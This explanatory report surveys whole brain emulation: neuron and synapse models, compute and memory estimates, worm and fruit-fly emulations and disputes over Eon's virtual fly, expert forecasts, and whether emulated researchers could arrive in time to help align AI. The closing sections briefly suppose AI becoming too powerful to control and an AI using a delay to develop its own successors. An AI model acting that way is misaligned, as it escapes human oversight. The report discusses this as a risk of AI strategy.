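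Both models can treat a neuron as a single point with the same voltage everywhere. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to their difference in voltage. The position of a synapse then matters, because several inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local spike there, while the same inputs scattered across the cell might not. Modellers have used thousands of compartments for a single neuron, but two to five may be enough for many purposes.

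Synapses need equations too. In the crudest models, every incoming spike has the same effect. In the Tsodyks-Markram model, each synapse has a limited supply of chemical messenger. Rapid firing depletes this supply and weakens the synapse over a second or so, and the synapse regains its strength as the supply recovers.

### Fitting the model to a brain

The equations contain quantities such as R and τ that differ from cell to cell. To find them, researchers record a real neuron, run the model on the same input and adjust the values until the model's output matches the recording. Some newer programs adjust the values with gradient descent, which is also used to train artificial neural networks.

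A good match doesn't prove that the values are right, because very different settings can produce the same activity. For example, Lu and colleagues built a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and fitted it to brain scans of a person looking at pictures. Its activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with the scans, but its wiring wasn't copied from anyone. MRI scans can't show individual synapses, so the team drew the connections at random, using probabilities estimated from the scans.

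Experimenters can rule out wrong settings by interfering with neurons instead of just watching them. In animals they use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so a laser can switch them on or off. They can't do this in a living person for ethical and technical reasons. The best recordings from human patients during surgery capture about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

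Researchers would therefore have to predict most of a human brain's settings from its structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do this in worms, fish larvae and flies, where a single laboratory can record an animal's neurons, interfere with them and then map the same brain. Living slices of human tissue left over from brain surgery could help check whether the predictions also hold for people. The plan is sensible, but nobody can yet reliably work out what a circuit does from its structure alone.

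### Running it

Computing is the easiest requirement to put numbers on, although the numbers are still rough. Suppose that each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations and each synapse follows the Tsodyks-Markram model. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If a computer updates each of them 10,000 times a second with eight calculations per update, the synapses need 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The neurons add only about 3 × 10¹⁷, for a total of roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs 67 trillion FLOP/s on calculations of this type:

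1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 200,000 chips

Advertised speeds for these chips are much higher, but a sparsely connected brain model can't reach them because they apply to the dense matrix multiplication used in AI models.

Most of this work is wasted because neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so almost all of the 10,000 updates occur when no spike has arrived. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far its state has drifted since the last spike. This takes about 100 calculations per spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 calculations a second instead of 80,000.

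The synapses then need less computing than the neurons, whose equations still require constant updating. The total falls to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which 5,000 chips could handle. But a silent synapse takes up as much memory as a busy one. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses occupy 2.7 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing the model takes about 34,000 chips. Long-term plasticity would add more data for every synapse, while using less precise numbers and removing very weak synapses would save space. Depending on these choices, the model needs 10,000 to 40,000 chips. This range assumes that signals between chips don't become a bottleneck, which they might, and that removing weak synapses does no harm, which nobody has tested at this scale.

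Sandberg and Bostrom made similar estimates in 2008 for several levels of detail. The five-compartment example fits between two of them:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Five-compartment example | Voltages and channels in a few parts of each neuron | 2,700 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
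| Electrophysiology | The same in about 10,000 parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The example needs less memory than the spiking network because it has only about a sixth of the quadrillion synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. The level of detail simulated affects the computing needed far more than any improvement in programming does. Moving from five compartments to full electrophysiology multiplies the computing by about 700, and adding the small molecules multiplies it by another thousand.

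Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when $1 billion would buy the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needed for a spiking network. An optimistic trend put the date at about 2008, and a cautious one at about 2023. The cautious forecast was close, since the American supercomputer El Capitan exceeded 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024 and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million. El Capitan also has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the five-compartment example. But memory has grown much more slowly than speed. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only about 540 times as much memory.

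The simulation by Lu and colleagues illustrates how such estimates differ from practice. It used simple point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, fewer than a third of the human total. Even on 14,012 graphics chips, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

### Giving it a body

An emulated brain without a body would receive no sensations and have nothing to move. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. An adequate body is feasible, since an ordinary workstation could already simulate a 200-bone skeleton in 2008. Even simulating a convincing world for all the senses would take only several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power the brain itself needs in the 200,000-chip estimate.

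People disagree about whether an emulation would need a copy of the original person's body. A pianist's skills depend on the length of her fingers and the strength of her muscles, and hormones from elsewhere in the body affect mood and drives. Yet people who lose a limb or receive an artificial inner ear remain recognisably themselves. Their brains adapt, and an emulation in an unfamiliar body would have to adapt too, which it could do only if its makers had reproduced the brain's plasticity accurately.

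### The missing rules of plasticity

A government with enough money to buy thousands of microscopes and chips would still lack the rules of plasticity, because nobody has worked them out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs for two human-scale models, both of which leave out long-term plasticity. An emulation built on either could react to events and perhaps hold a short conversation, but it would form no lasting memories.

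Neuroscientists do have partial rules. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires afterwards. A common version makes the change in strength shrink exponentially with the time Δt between the two spikes:

change in strength = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

A is positive when the sending neuron fires first and negative when it fires second, and τ here sets how close together the spikes must be. This rule doesn't predict what happens when neurons fire quickly or in bursts, so researchers have proposed others that account for several spikes or for the calcium that enters the cell. They have tested these rules mostly under artificial stimulation in the laboratory, and it is unknown whether the rules also hold during the brain's normal activity.

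Plasticity also happens at several speeds. A synapse weakens with repeated use and recovers within seconds, undergoes longer-lasting changes in strength over minutes to hours, and may appear or disappear over days or weeks. The slower changes depend on chains of chemical reactions, genes switching on and the cell making new proteins, all of which are harder to measure than voltage.

The brain's wiring doesn't change once the tissue is fixed, so a laboratory can take years to map it. But to discover the rules by which synapses change, researchers need to see the same synapse before and after a change and know what signals it received in between. Electron and expansion microscopy can't provide this because they require a dead brain. Light microscopes can image living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, and they resolve details of 500 to 1,000 nanometres, wider than many synapses.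 Comparing the brain maps of a trained and an untrained animal doesn't solve the problem either, because the brains would have differed without the training, and nobody has measured by how much.

Neurons grown in a dish offer a way around this. A laboratory could stimulate thousands of similar cells, preserve them after different lengths of time and examine the molecules in each. Each cell would provide at most one before-and-after comparison. If each measurement cost between $30 and $100, which is only a guess, a million would cost up to $100 million and a hundred million up to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, or whether cells in a dish learn as they would in a brain. Atom-by-atom simulations of the chemistry can't yet replace these experiments because they rarely cover more than a few millionths of a second.

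The rules for how synapses change are probably similar in most people, so researchers might have to discover them only once, whereas every new emulation would need its own scan of the wiring. But researchers would have to get the rules very accurate. When a synapse changes in slightly the wrong way, it alters the activity that drives the next change, so errors can build on each other. An emulation might therefore pass every test in its first hour and still become a different person over the following year.

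## How well do existing emulations of animal brains work?

Models based on the wiring of a whole brain exist only for very small animals, and they reproduce only a few of the animal's behaviours. They are easy to overrate, because a virtual animal can walk convincingly if its makers trained its body to walk, regardless of what its simulated brain does. Judging a model therefore requires knowing what researchers mapped, what they had to assume and how they compared the model with the living animal.

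### A worm that moves but doesn't learn

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that this first map combined parts of several worms and recorded about 5,000 synapses and 600 gap junctions. Laboratories have since mapped about ten individual worms. Two worms of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections and still show typical worm behaviour, so a good model presumably doesn't need to get every connection right.

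OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, tried to build a complete virtual worm, from ion channels up to behaviour. Biologists had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team filled the gaps with data on similar channels in other species. The virtual worm crawls, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body, so nothing it touches or smells affects what it does.

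BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closed this loop. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. The team could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings, so it grouped the others by function and gave each group suitable settings. It then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in living worms. The match is loose, with the model's correlations typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076).

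The virtual worm has 96 muscles, and its only behaviour is to zigzag towards an attractive chemical. It no longer moves forward properly when the researchers delete its synapses or its neurons' branches, so the simulated nervous system contributes to the movement. Living worms also learn to approach smells they have met with food and to avoid smells they have met with harm, but neither virtual worm reproduces this. BAAIWorm has fewer than half of a living worm's neurons, which is below the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation.

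Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the worms' biology, so the networks are simulations rather than emulations. They could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

The fruit fly provides much better evidence. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire connectome, the map of a female fly's brain published that year, into a working model of 127,400 neurons. All of them follow the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and a threshold of −45. The connections follow an equally simple rule:

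strength of a connection = ± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits the second. This depends on the chemical messenger the first neuron releases, which software had predicted. The team was free to choose only one number, the 0.275, and didn't train the model on any behaviour.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

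The team also tested 106 types of neuron from the brain region that controls feeding. In living flies, it switched on each type with light and watched the proboscis. In the model, it switched on the same type and checked whether MN9 fired.

| | Living flies extended the proboscis | Living flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

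The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. This is probably the source of a figure later publicised by Eon Systems, a brain emulation company in San Francisco. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes an Eon co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, who wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, and a model that always predicted "no extension" would have scored 87 per cent. The model's results for the 14 types that do have an effect are more informative. It found 10 of them with only one false alarm, whereas 11 random guesses would have found one or two.

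Experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could test. The figure falls to 84 per cent without the 106-type screen, which included many easy negative predictions. The remaining predictions covered harder questions, such as which neurons respond to water and which a fly needs in order to drink.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. In the model, taste neurons known as Ir94e suppressed feeding, although biologists had thought they attracted flies to weak salt. The suppression was too weak to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, which a bitter taste does. Experiments on living flies confirmed both results. The model also did well on grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first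 group would strongly activate that neuron, though the wiring diagram might suggest that both would. Recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction.

The model's mistakes are just as useful. A neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps to drive MN9. In a living fly, the second neuron is probably active much of the time, so silencing it lets the third fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. A neuron called Usnea is also important for feeding in living flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing Usnea. Neuropeptides are small protein-like signals that can travel outside the wiring, and the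 connectome doesn't record them.

### Did Eon upload a fly?

In March 2026 Eon, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive made a bold claim for it. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A technical account followed two days later. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

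1. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the 2024 brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One sets the walking speed, for example, and two others control steering.
4. A virtual body with 87 joints carries out the commands, using controllers trained to imitate real flies. Its movement changes what the fly senses next.

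The brain model therefore chooses between actions, while the controllers supply the movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into coordinated steps, but Eon's simulated fly has none of these neurons. A living fly also has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon used a handful of them, and its staff manually set how strongly each one affects the body. They also added a model of the fly's visual system, but described its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the simulated fly does. The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories.

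Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the whole brain model and told the body to groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk. This convincingly shows that we can't judge the brain model from the video, though the model could still be right.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), from Bing Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington, demonstrated the problem by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. The researchers randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train an artificial network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although worms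 have no legs. All the learning took place in the translating network, and the researchers argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, raised the same doubt about Eon. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said that a random network joined to the same body in the same way might also produce a walking fly. The article reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says the links were set by hand. The doubt applies either way, because the controllers could already walk. Eon could answer it by shuffling the brain model's connections and running the virtual fly again. The 2024 model passed that test without a body, but Eon has published no such result for the fly in the video. Shiu conceded that the virtual fly is "not a full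 blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Andregg didn't explain how the 91 per cent figure was measured, and the technical account has no score for the virtual fly's behaviour. In the 2024 model, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions agreed with experiments. If the figure comes from there, it describes how well a brain model without a body predicted the roles of particular neurons in feeding and grooming. It doesn't mean that the virtual fly does 91 per cent of what a fly does, or that its movements are 91 per cent accurate.

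The map of the male fly, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the motor neurons within one animal. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million synaptic connections in the map. A model based on it could replace Eon's walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. In 2025, Brunton's laboratory used simulations of nerve cord wiring to identify a circuit that generates the rhythm of walking.

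According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), human experts spent an estimated 44 person-years checking the new map, but only 40.1 per cent of its synaptic connections join two neurons they have checked. The map also doesn't include muscles or record how each neuron responds to its inputs.

### Fish, mice and people

Neuroscientists have mapped the fly's wiring but have recorded only about 1 per cent of its neurons at once. In a larval zebrafish, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, they can record about 80 per cent, but in September 2026 they were still proofreading its connectome. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons describes simZFish, which combines a simple network of neurons with a virtual body and eyes. It reproduces one family of behaviours, the fish's movements in response to what it sees, and its makers have also used it to control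 a swimming robot.

Zebrafish researchers have a better way of scoring models than watching videos. A benchmark called ZAPBench tests how well a model can use recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in a living larva to forecast what those neurons will do next. The test doesn't include a simulated body, so a well-trained body can't improve a model's score. But a model could still forecast the activity correctly without reproducing its causes, as the networks trained on worm recordings do.

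Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain down to its synapses. The largest such map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

Models of the mouse brain therefore rely on assumptions about wiring. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex. They estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the simulated neurons fired like those in living mice. The Allen Institute now reports models of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. Researchers can use such a model to test whether a proposed circuit could produce the activity they observe. No model of a rodent's brain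 tissue yet controls a virtual body, so these models can't be scored on behaviour.

The human equivalent of the mouse map is the barely proofread cubic millimetre of cortex described earlier. The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues has randomly drawn connections and is mainly a test of computers. It runs far slower than a real brain because signals take time to travel between its chips, and it doesn't remember or decide anything as a person would.

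### Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and Stanford

Large budgets haven't made up for the missing data. The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005 with the goal of simulating a rodent brain. By the time it closed at the end of 2024, it had produced a model of 4.2 million rat neurons, less than a tenth of what Schons counts as a full rat brain, with most of the wiring inferred from statistical rules. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, started in 2013 with a planned ten-year budget of about €1 billion. It ended in 2023 and left behind EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain data and software. Both projects produced useful tools, but neither produced a working copy of a brain.

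The *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), from Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, sets out ten rounds of experiments, each covering a different kind of mental activity. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. Powerful MRI scanners record where their brains are active, and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic field record when. The team will use the data to train a single model to predict human brain activity. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a Slovenian news report, compares this to training a language model on text.

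The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that collecting the data for Stanford's model will take five years and that it is unclear whether the model will be feasible or useful. Even if it works, it will be a simulation rather than an emulation, because scanners outside the skull can't pick out individual neurons. It might still help doctors predict how a treatment affects brain activity.

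### Can wiring alone reveal what a brain does?

In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on digital brains, argues that the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans doesn't contain enough information to emulate its brain, since scientists have had the complete diagram for decades and still can't do it. That history alone doesn't prove this, because for most of that time nobody could record many neurons in a moving worm, and emulation projects had little money.

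A direct experiment supports him more strongly. Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't follow the routes the connectome would predict, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation of the worm included any of them when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025.

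Even without such signals, the same wiring can produce different activity. In the previous section's example, a current that raised a neuron's voltage by 15 millivolts never made it fire. If the neuron's membrane had twice the resistance, the same current would make it fire about 45 times a second, but a connectome would not show the difference in resistance.

The classic evidence comes from Eve Marder's work on the small group of neurons that drives stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, each with different ion channels and synaptic strengths. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm, but versions that match under one set of conditions may behave differently under another. Conversely, in the living circuit,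 the same neurons with the same wiring produce different rhythms when experimenters add different neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested how well a connectome determines a network's activity. They built an artificial "teacher" network and a "student" network with the same connections but different settings for its individual neurons. Trained only on the teacher's task, the student often succeeded with activity unlike the teacher's. But when they also trained it to match recordings from a small sample of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to match too. This suggests that researchers may not have to record every neuron to emulate a brain. Real brains are harder, though, because maps of their connections contain errors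 and their neurons are far more complicated.

A model of the fly's visual system is similarly encouraging. Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 types of neuron from a connectome and trained the model's unknown settings on a visual task. The model predicted real neural activity across the fly's motion-detecting system, but the team had to know what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete, who directs a computational neuroscience centre at MIT, doubts this approach will extend easily to a whole brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits do.

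The success of Shiu's much cruder model doesn't contradict this, because the model was tested on less demanding questions. Feeding and grooming begin with known sensory neurons and end with known outputs, and most of the tests checked only whether a neuron was active or whether the fly moved. When many strong connections lead from one neuron to the next, the result is often the same for a wide range of settings. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the model to get exact firing rates right, and they warned that it would do badly in circuits with a lot of background inhibition or chemical signalling, as Phantom and Usnea had shown.

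A hungry fly extends its proboscis for sugar, while a fly that has just eaten may ignore it. Both flies have the wiring that the model copies, but the model has no hunger, so it can respond to sugar in only one way. Wiring seems to be a good guide to what an animal can do but a poor guide to what it will do in a given mood. For copying a person's values, knowing what the person will do matters at least as much as knowing what they can do.

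Worms and flies are also easier to emulate than people, for a reason that more computing power won't change. Their nervous systems vary so little between individuals that researchers can map one animal, record from a second and experiment on a third, then combine the results. A person's memories exist in only one brain, so researchers would have to predict that brain's settings from its structure. Zebrafish offer the first chance to practise this on the whole brain of a vertebrate. Google and its partners have released a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, which contains both the neural activity and the wiring of a single larva. Researchers can build a model from the wiring, use it to predict the activity and check the prediction against the recording from the same fish.

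## Could brain emulation arrive in time to make AI safer?

To make AI safer, supporters of brain emulation would need to emulate a human before AI built from scratch becomes too powerful to control. That goes far beyond predicting one fish's brain activity from its wiring, which would itself be a milestone for neuroscience. The supporters would copy a few trusted volunteers and run the copies fast, in large numbers, or both. In the cautious version of the plan, the copies work out how to align AI built from scratch before anyone finishes building it. In the ambitious version, they gradually improve themselves and become the first superhuman minds. Both versions assume that the copies would be trustworthy and ready in time.

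In her talk, which drew on Shulman's ideas, Salamon presented emulation as a platform for building safe AI because she didn't think the world could stop at emulation. Emulated researchers could design AI from scratch faster than biological ones, so that kind of AI would soon follow unless everyone gave up the research. She also pointed out that emulations would speed up along with computers. AI experiments become harder for a biological researcher to follow as chips get faster, but an emulation running on the same chips would see them go at the same pace as before. She was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first.

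The economist Robin Hanson assumed that emulation would come first. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulations are cheaper than human workers and do almost all the work. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) points out that this requires emulation to arrive long before other human-level AI. Emulations would need time to become cheap, and the economy would need time to settle around them, while some emulations were trying to build the AI that would replace them.

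The most concrete plan came in 2023 from David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad. He thought it might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discusses it with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dalrymple would expand brain tissue elevenfold in each direction, which turns a human brain and spinal cord into 1.9 cubic metres of gel. A suitable microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second:

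1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. Dalrymple also considered synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. About 300 synchrotron beamlines could do the same work for $3 billion, if engineers first made the imaging ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein, so this cheaper method works only if the shape of a synapse reveals which receptors it has. Dalrymple estimated about a 70 per cent chance that proteins in the cell membrane would be a serious obstacle.

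The estimate of microscope time already looks too high, because combining the speed of ExA-SPIM with the detail of LICONN would cut it several hundredfold. The plan's account of thinking holds up less well. Dalrymple reasoned that people react too quickly for slow chemistry to be involved, so a scan needs only the synapses and membranes. That may be true of a reaction that lasts a second, but safety research takes weeks and months, and a researcher has to remember on Friday what she worked out on Monday. The discussion itself raises the possibility that the emulation would resemble the patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

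### Forecasts for a human emulation

Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, using randomly chosen values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's computing budget, the improvement in computers, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. In each future, emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Sandberg warned that the inputs were mostly "the author's own guesses".

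For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists and received 312 replies in late 2024. Some respondents specialised in how the brain stores memories, and most had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Each gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045 and an emulated mouse around 2065.

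The third forecast comes from Schons, who had spent a year studying the engineering and led the 2025 report on brain emulation. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he expects a good model of a fly or fish brain within three to eight years and, if that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion. The first human emulation would follow in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions.

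| Forecast for a human emulation | Early date | Central date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | 2053 (25% chance by then) | 2064 | 2080 (75%) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, surveyed in 2024 | 2075 (10%) | 2125 | 2200 (90%) |
| Schons, 2026 | None given | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |

All of these dates are uncertain. Sandberg's assume that emulation is possible, and in 56 per cent of the futures he modelled, fast enough computers were the last requirement to be met. He expected an emulation to need roughly the "electrophysiology" level of detail, which takes about 700 times as much computing as the five-compartment model. If the simpler model is good enough, suitable computers already exist and neuroscience becomes the most likely cause of delay. Sandberg thought that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress.

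The survey's date of 2125 is less exact than it sounds. Respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of the memory specialists replied, and they replied before PATHFINDER and LICONN made brain mapping much cheaper. They were also judging a demanding goal, a copy whose behaviour nobody could tell from the original's.

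Schons's forecast is the best informed and the earliest, but the safety plan needs a copy of a trusted person, with that person's memories and character, and he doesn't say when that might arrive. He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains rather than copy one person, which would be a further step. The neuroscientists were unsure whether such a copy is possible. Their median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain, together with recordings from other members of the species, could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. Recordings from the same brain before death raised this to 62 per cent.

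AI built from scratch is on a much shorter timetable than brain emulation. The forecasts that Sarma and colleagues collected mostly put human-level AI in the 2030s or 2040s. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

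A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, but OpenAI could miss its target by fifteen years and still finish before Schons's central date for a generic human emulation. OpenAI also wants its automated researcher to work on alignment, the job emulated people would do under the cautious plan. Few people are working to help emulation catch up; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 work directly on it worldwide. Schons took up the subject because he hoped it would reduce the risks of advanced AI, but AI is developing so fast that he is now less sure it can.

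### If AI helps to build the emulation

Salamon mentioned another order of events, in which people use a partly controlled AI to develop emulation and then use the emulations to develop better AI. This rescues the plan only if the emulations follow quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the online forum LessWrong, estimates how quickly they could. It supposes that AI has already taken over the intellectual work, such as tracing neurons and designing experiments. Three physical jobs remain, and each depends on the one before:

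1. Learning the rules by which neurons change takes 3 to 12 months. Every batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least one batch to find the rules and another to check them.
2. Testing the method on a mouse takes 2 to 4 months. A laboratory has to scan the brain, run the emulation, compare its behaviour with a living mouse's and probably correct some mistakes.
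3. Preparing, scanning and reconstructing the human brain takes 2 to 4 months, using thousands of microscopes at once.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, six months might be enough if everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely.

The second step looks too short for this purpose. In a few months, researchers might show that an emulated mouse runs, eats and remembers a maze. But small errors in plasticity build up slowly, and people about to trust an emulation with the future would want to know that it stays the same person for years. Running the emulation faster helps only a little, because it has to be compared with a living animal that ages at the normal rate. A cautious laboratory would probably also test monkeys before it destroyed a volunteer's brain.

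Very capable AI might speed this up by simulating molecules to work out the rules of plasticity, which would remove most of the wait for cells to grow. With current methods, one simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though better algorithms could change that. Dalrymple expected AI to have the most trouble building and maintaining the microscopes. Sandberg worried more about diagnosis, because when the emulation doesn't match the animal, the fault may lie in the scan, the software or some part of biology that nobody thought to measure. Schons argues that the process has dozens of steps that have to happen in order, so greatly speeding up some of them doesn't speed up the whole process by the same amount.

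A delay of one or two years would matter more for brain emulation than for most technologies, because the AI that had just become good enough to develop emulation could use that time to develop its own successors.

### The price of an hour's thought

Suppose an emulation did arrive in time. It would need about 20,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. Companies rent these chips out for about $2 an hour each:

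20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 per hour

Depending on the size of the model, the memo gives a range of $20,000 to $80,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour.

Running the emulation faster would spread this cost over more thinking, but not by much. The model updates its neurons every 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any of them starts the next. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. It has 100 microseconds for each step at normal human speed and 20 at five times that speed, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed it has only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough to update the neurons.

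An hour of an emulation's thinking would therefore cost at least $8,000, or 40 times as much as hiring the professional. AI built from scratch is cheaper than either. A language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need hours, at $8,000 or more each. The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading model.

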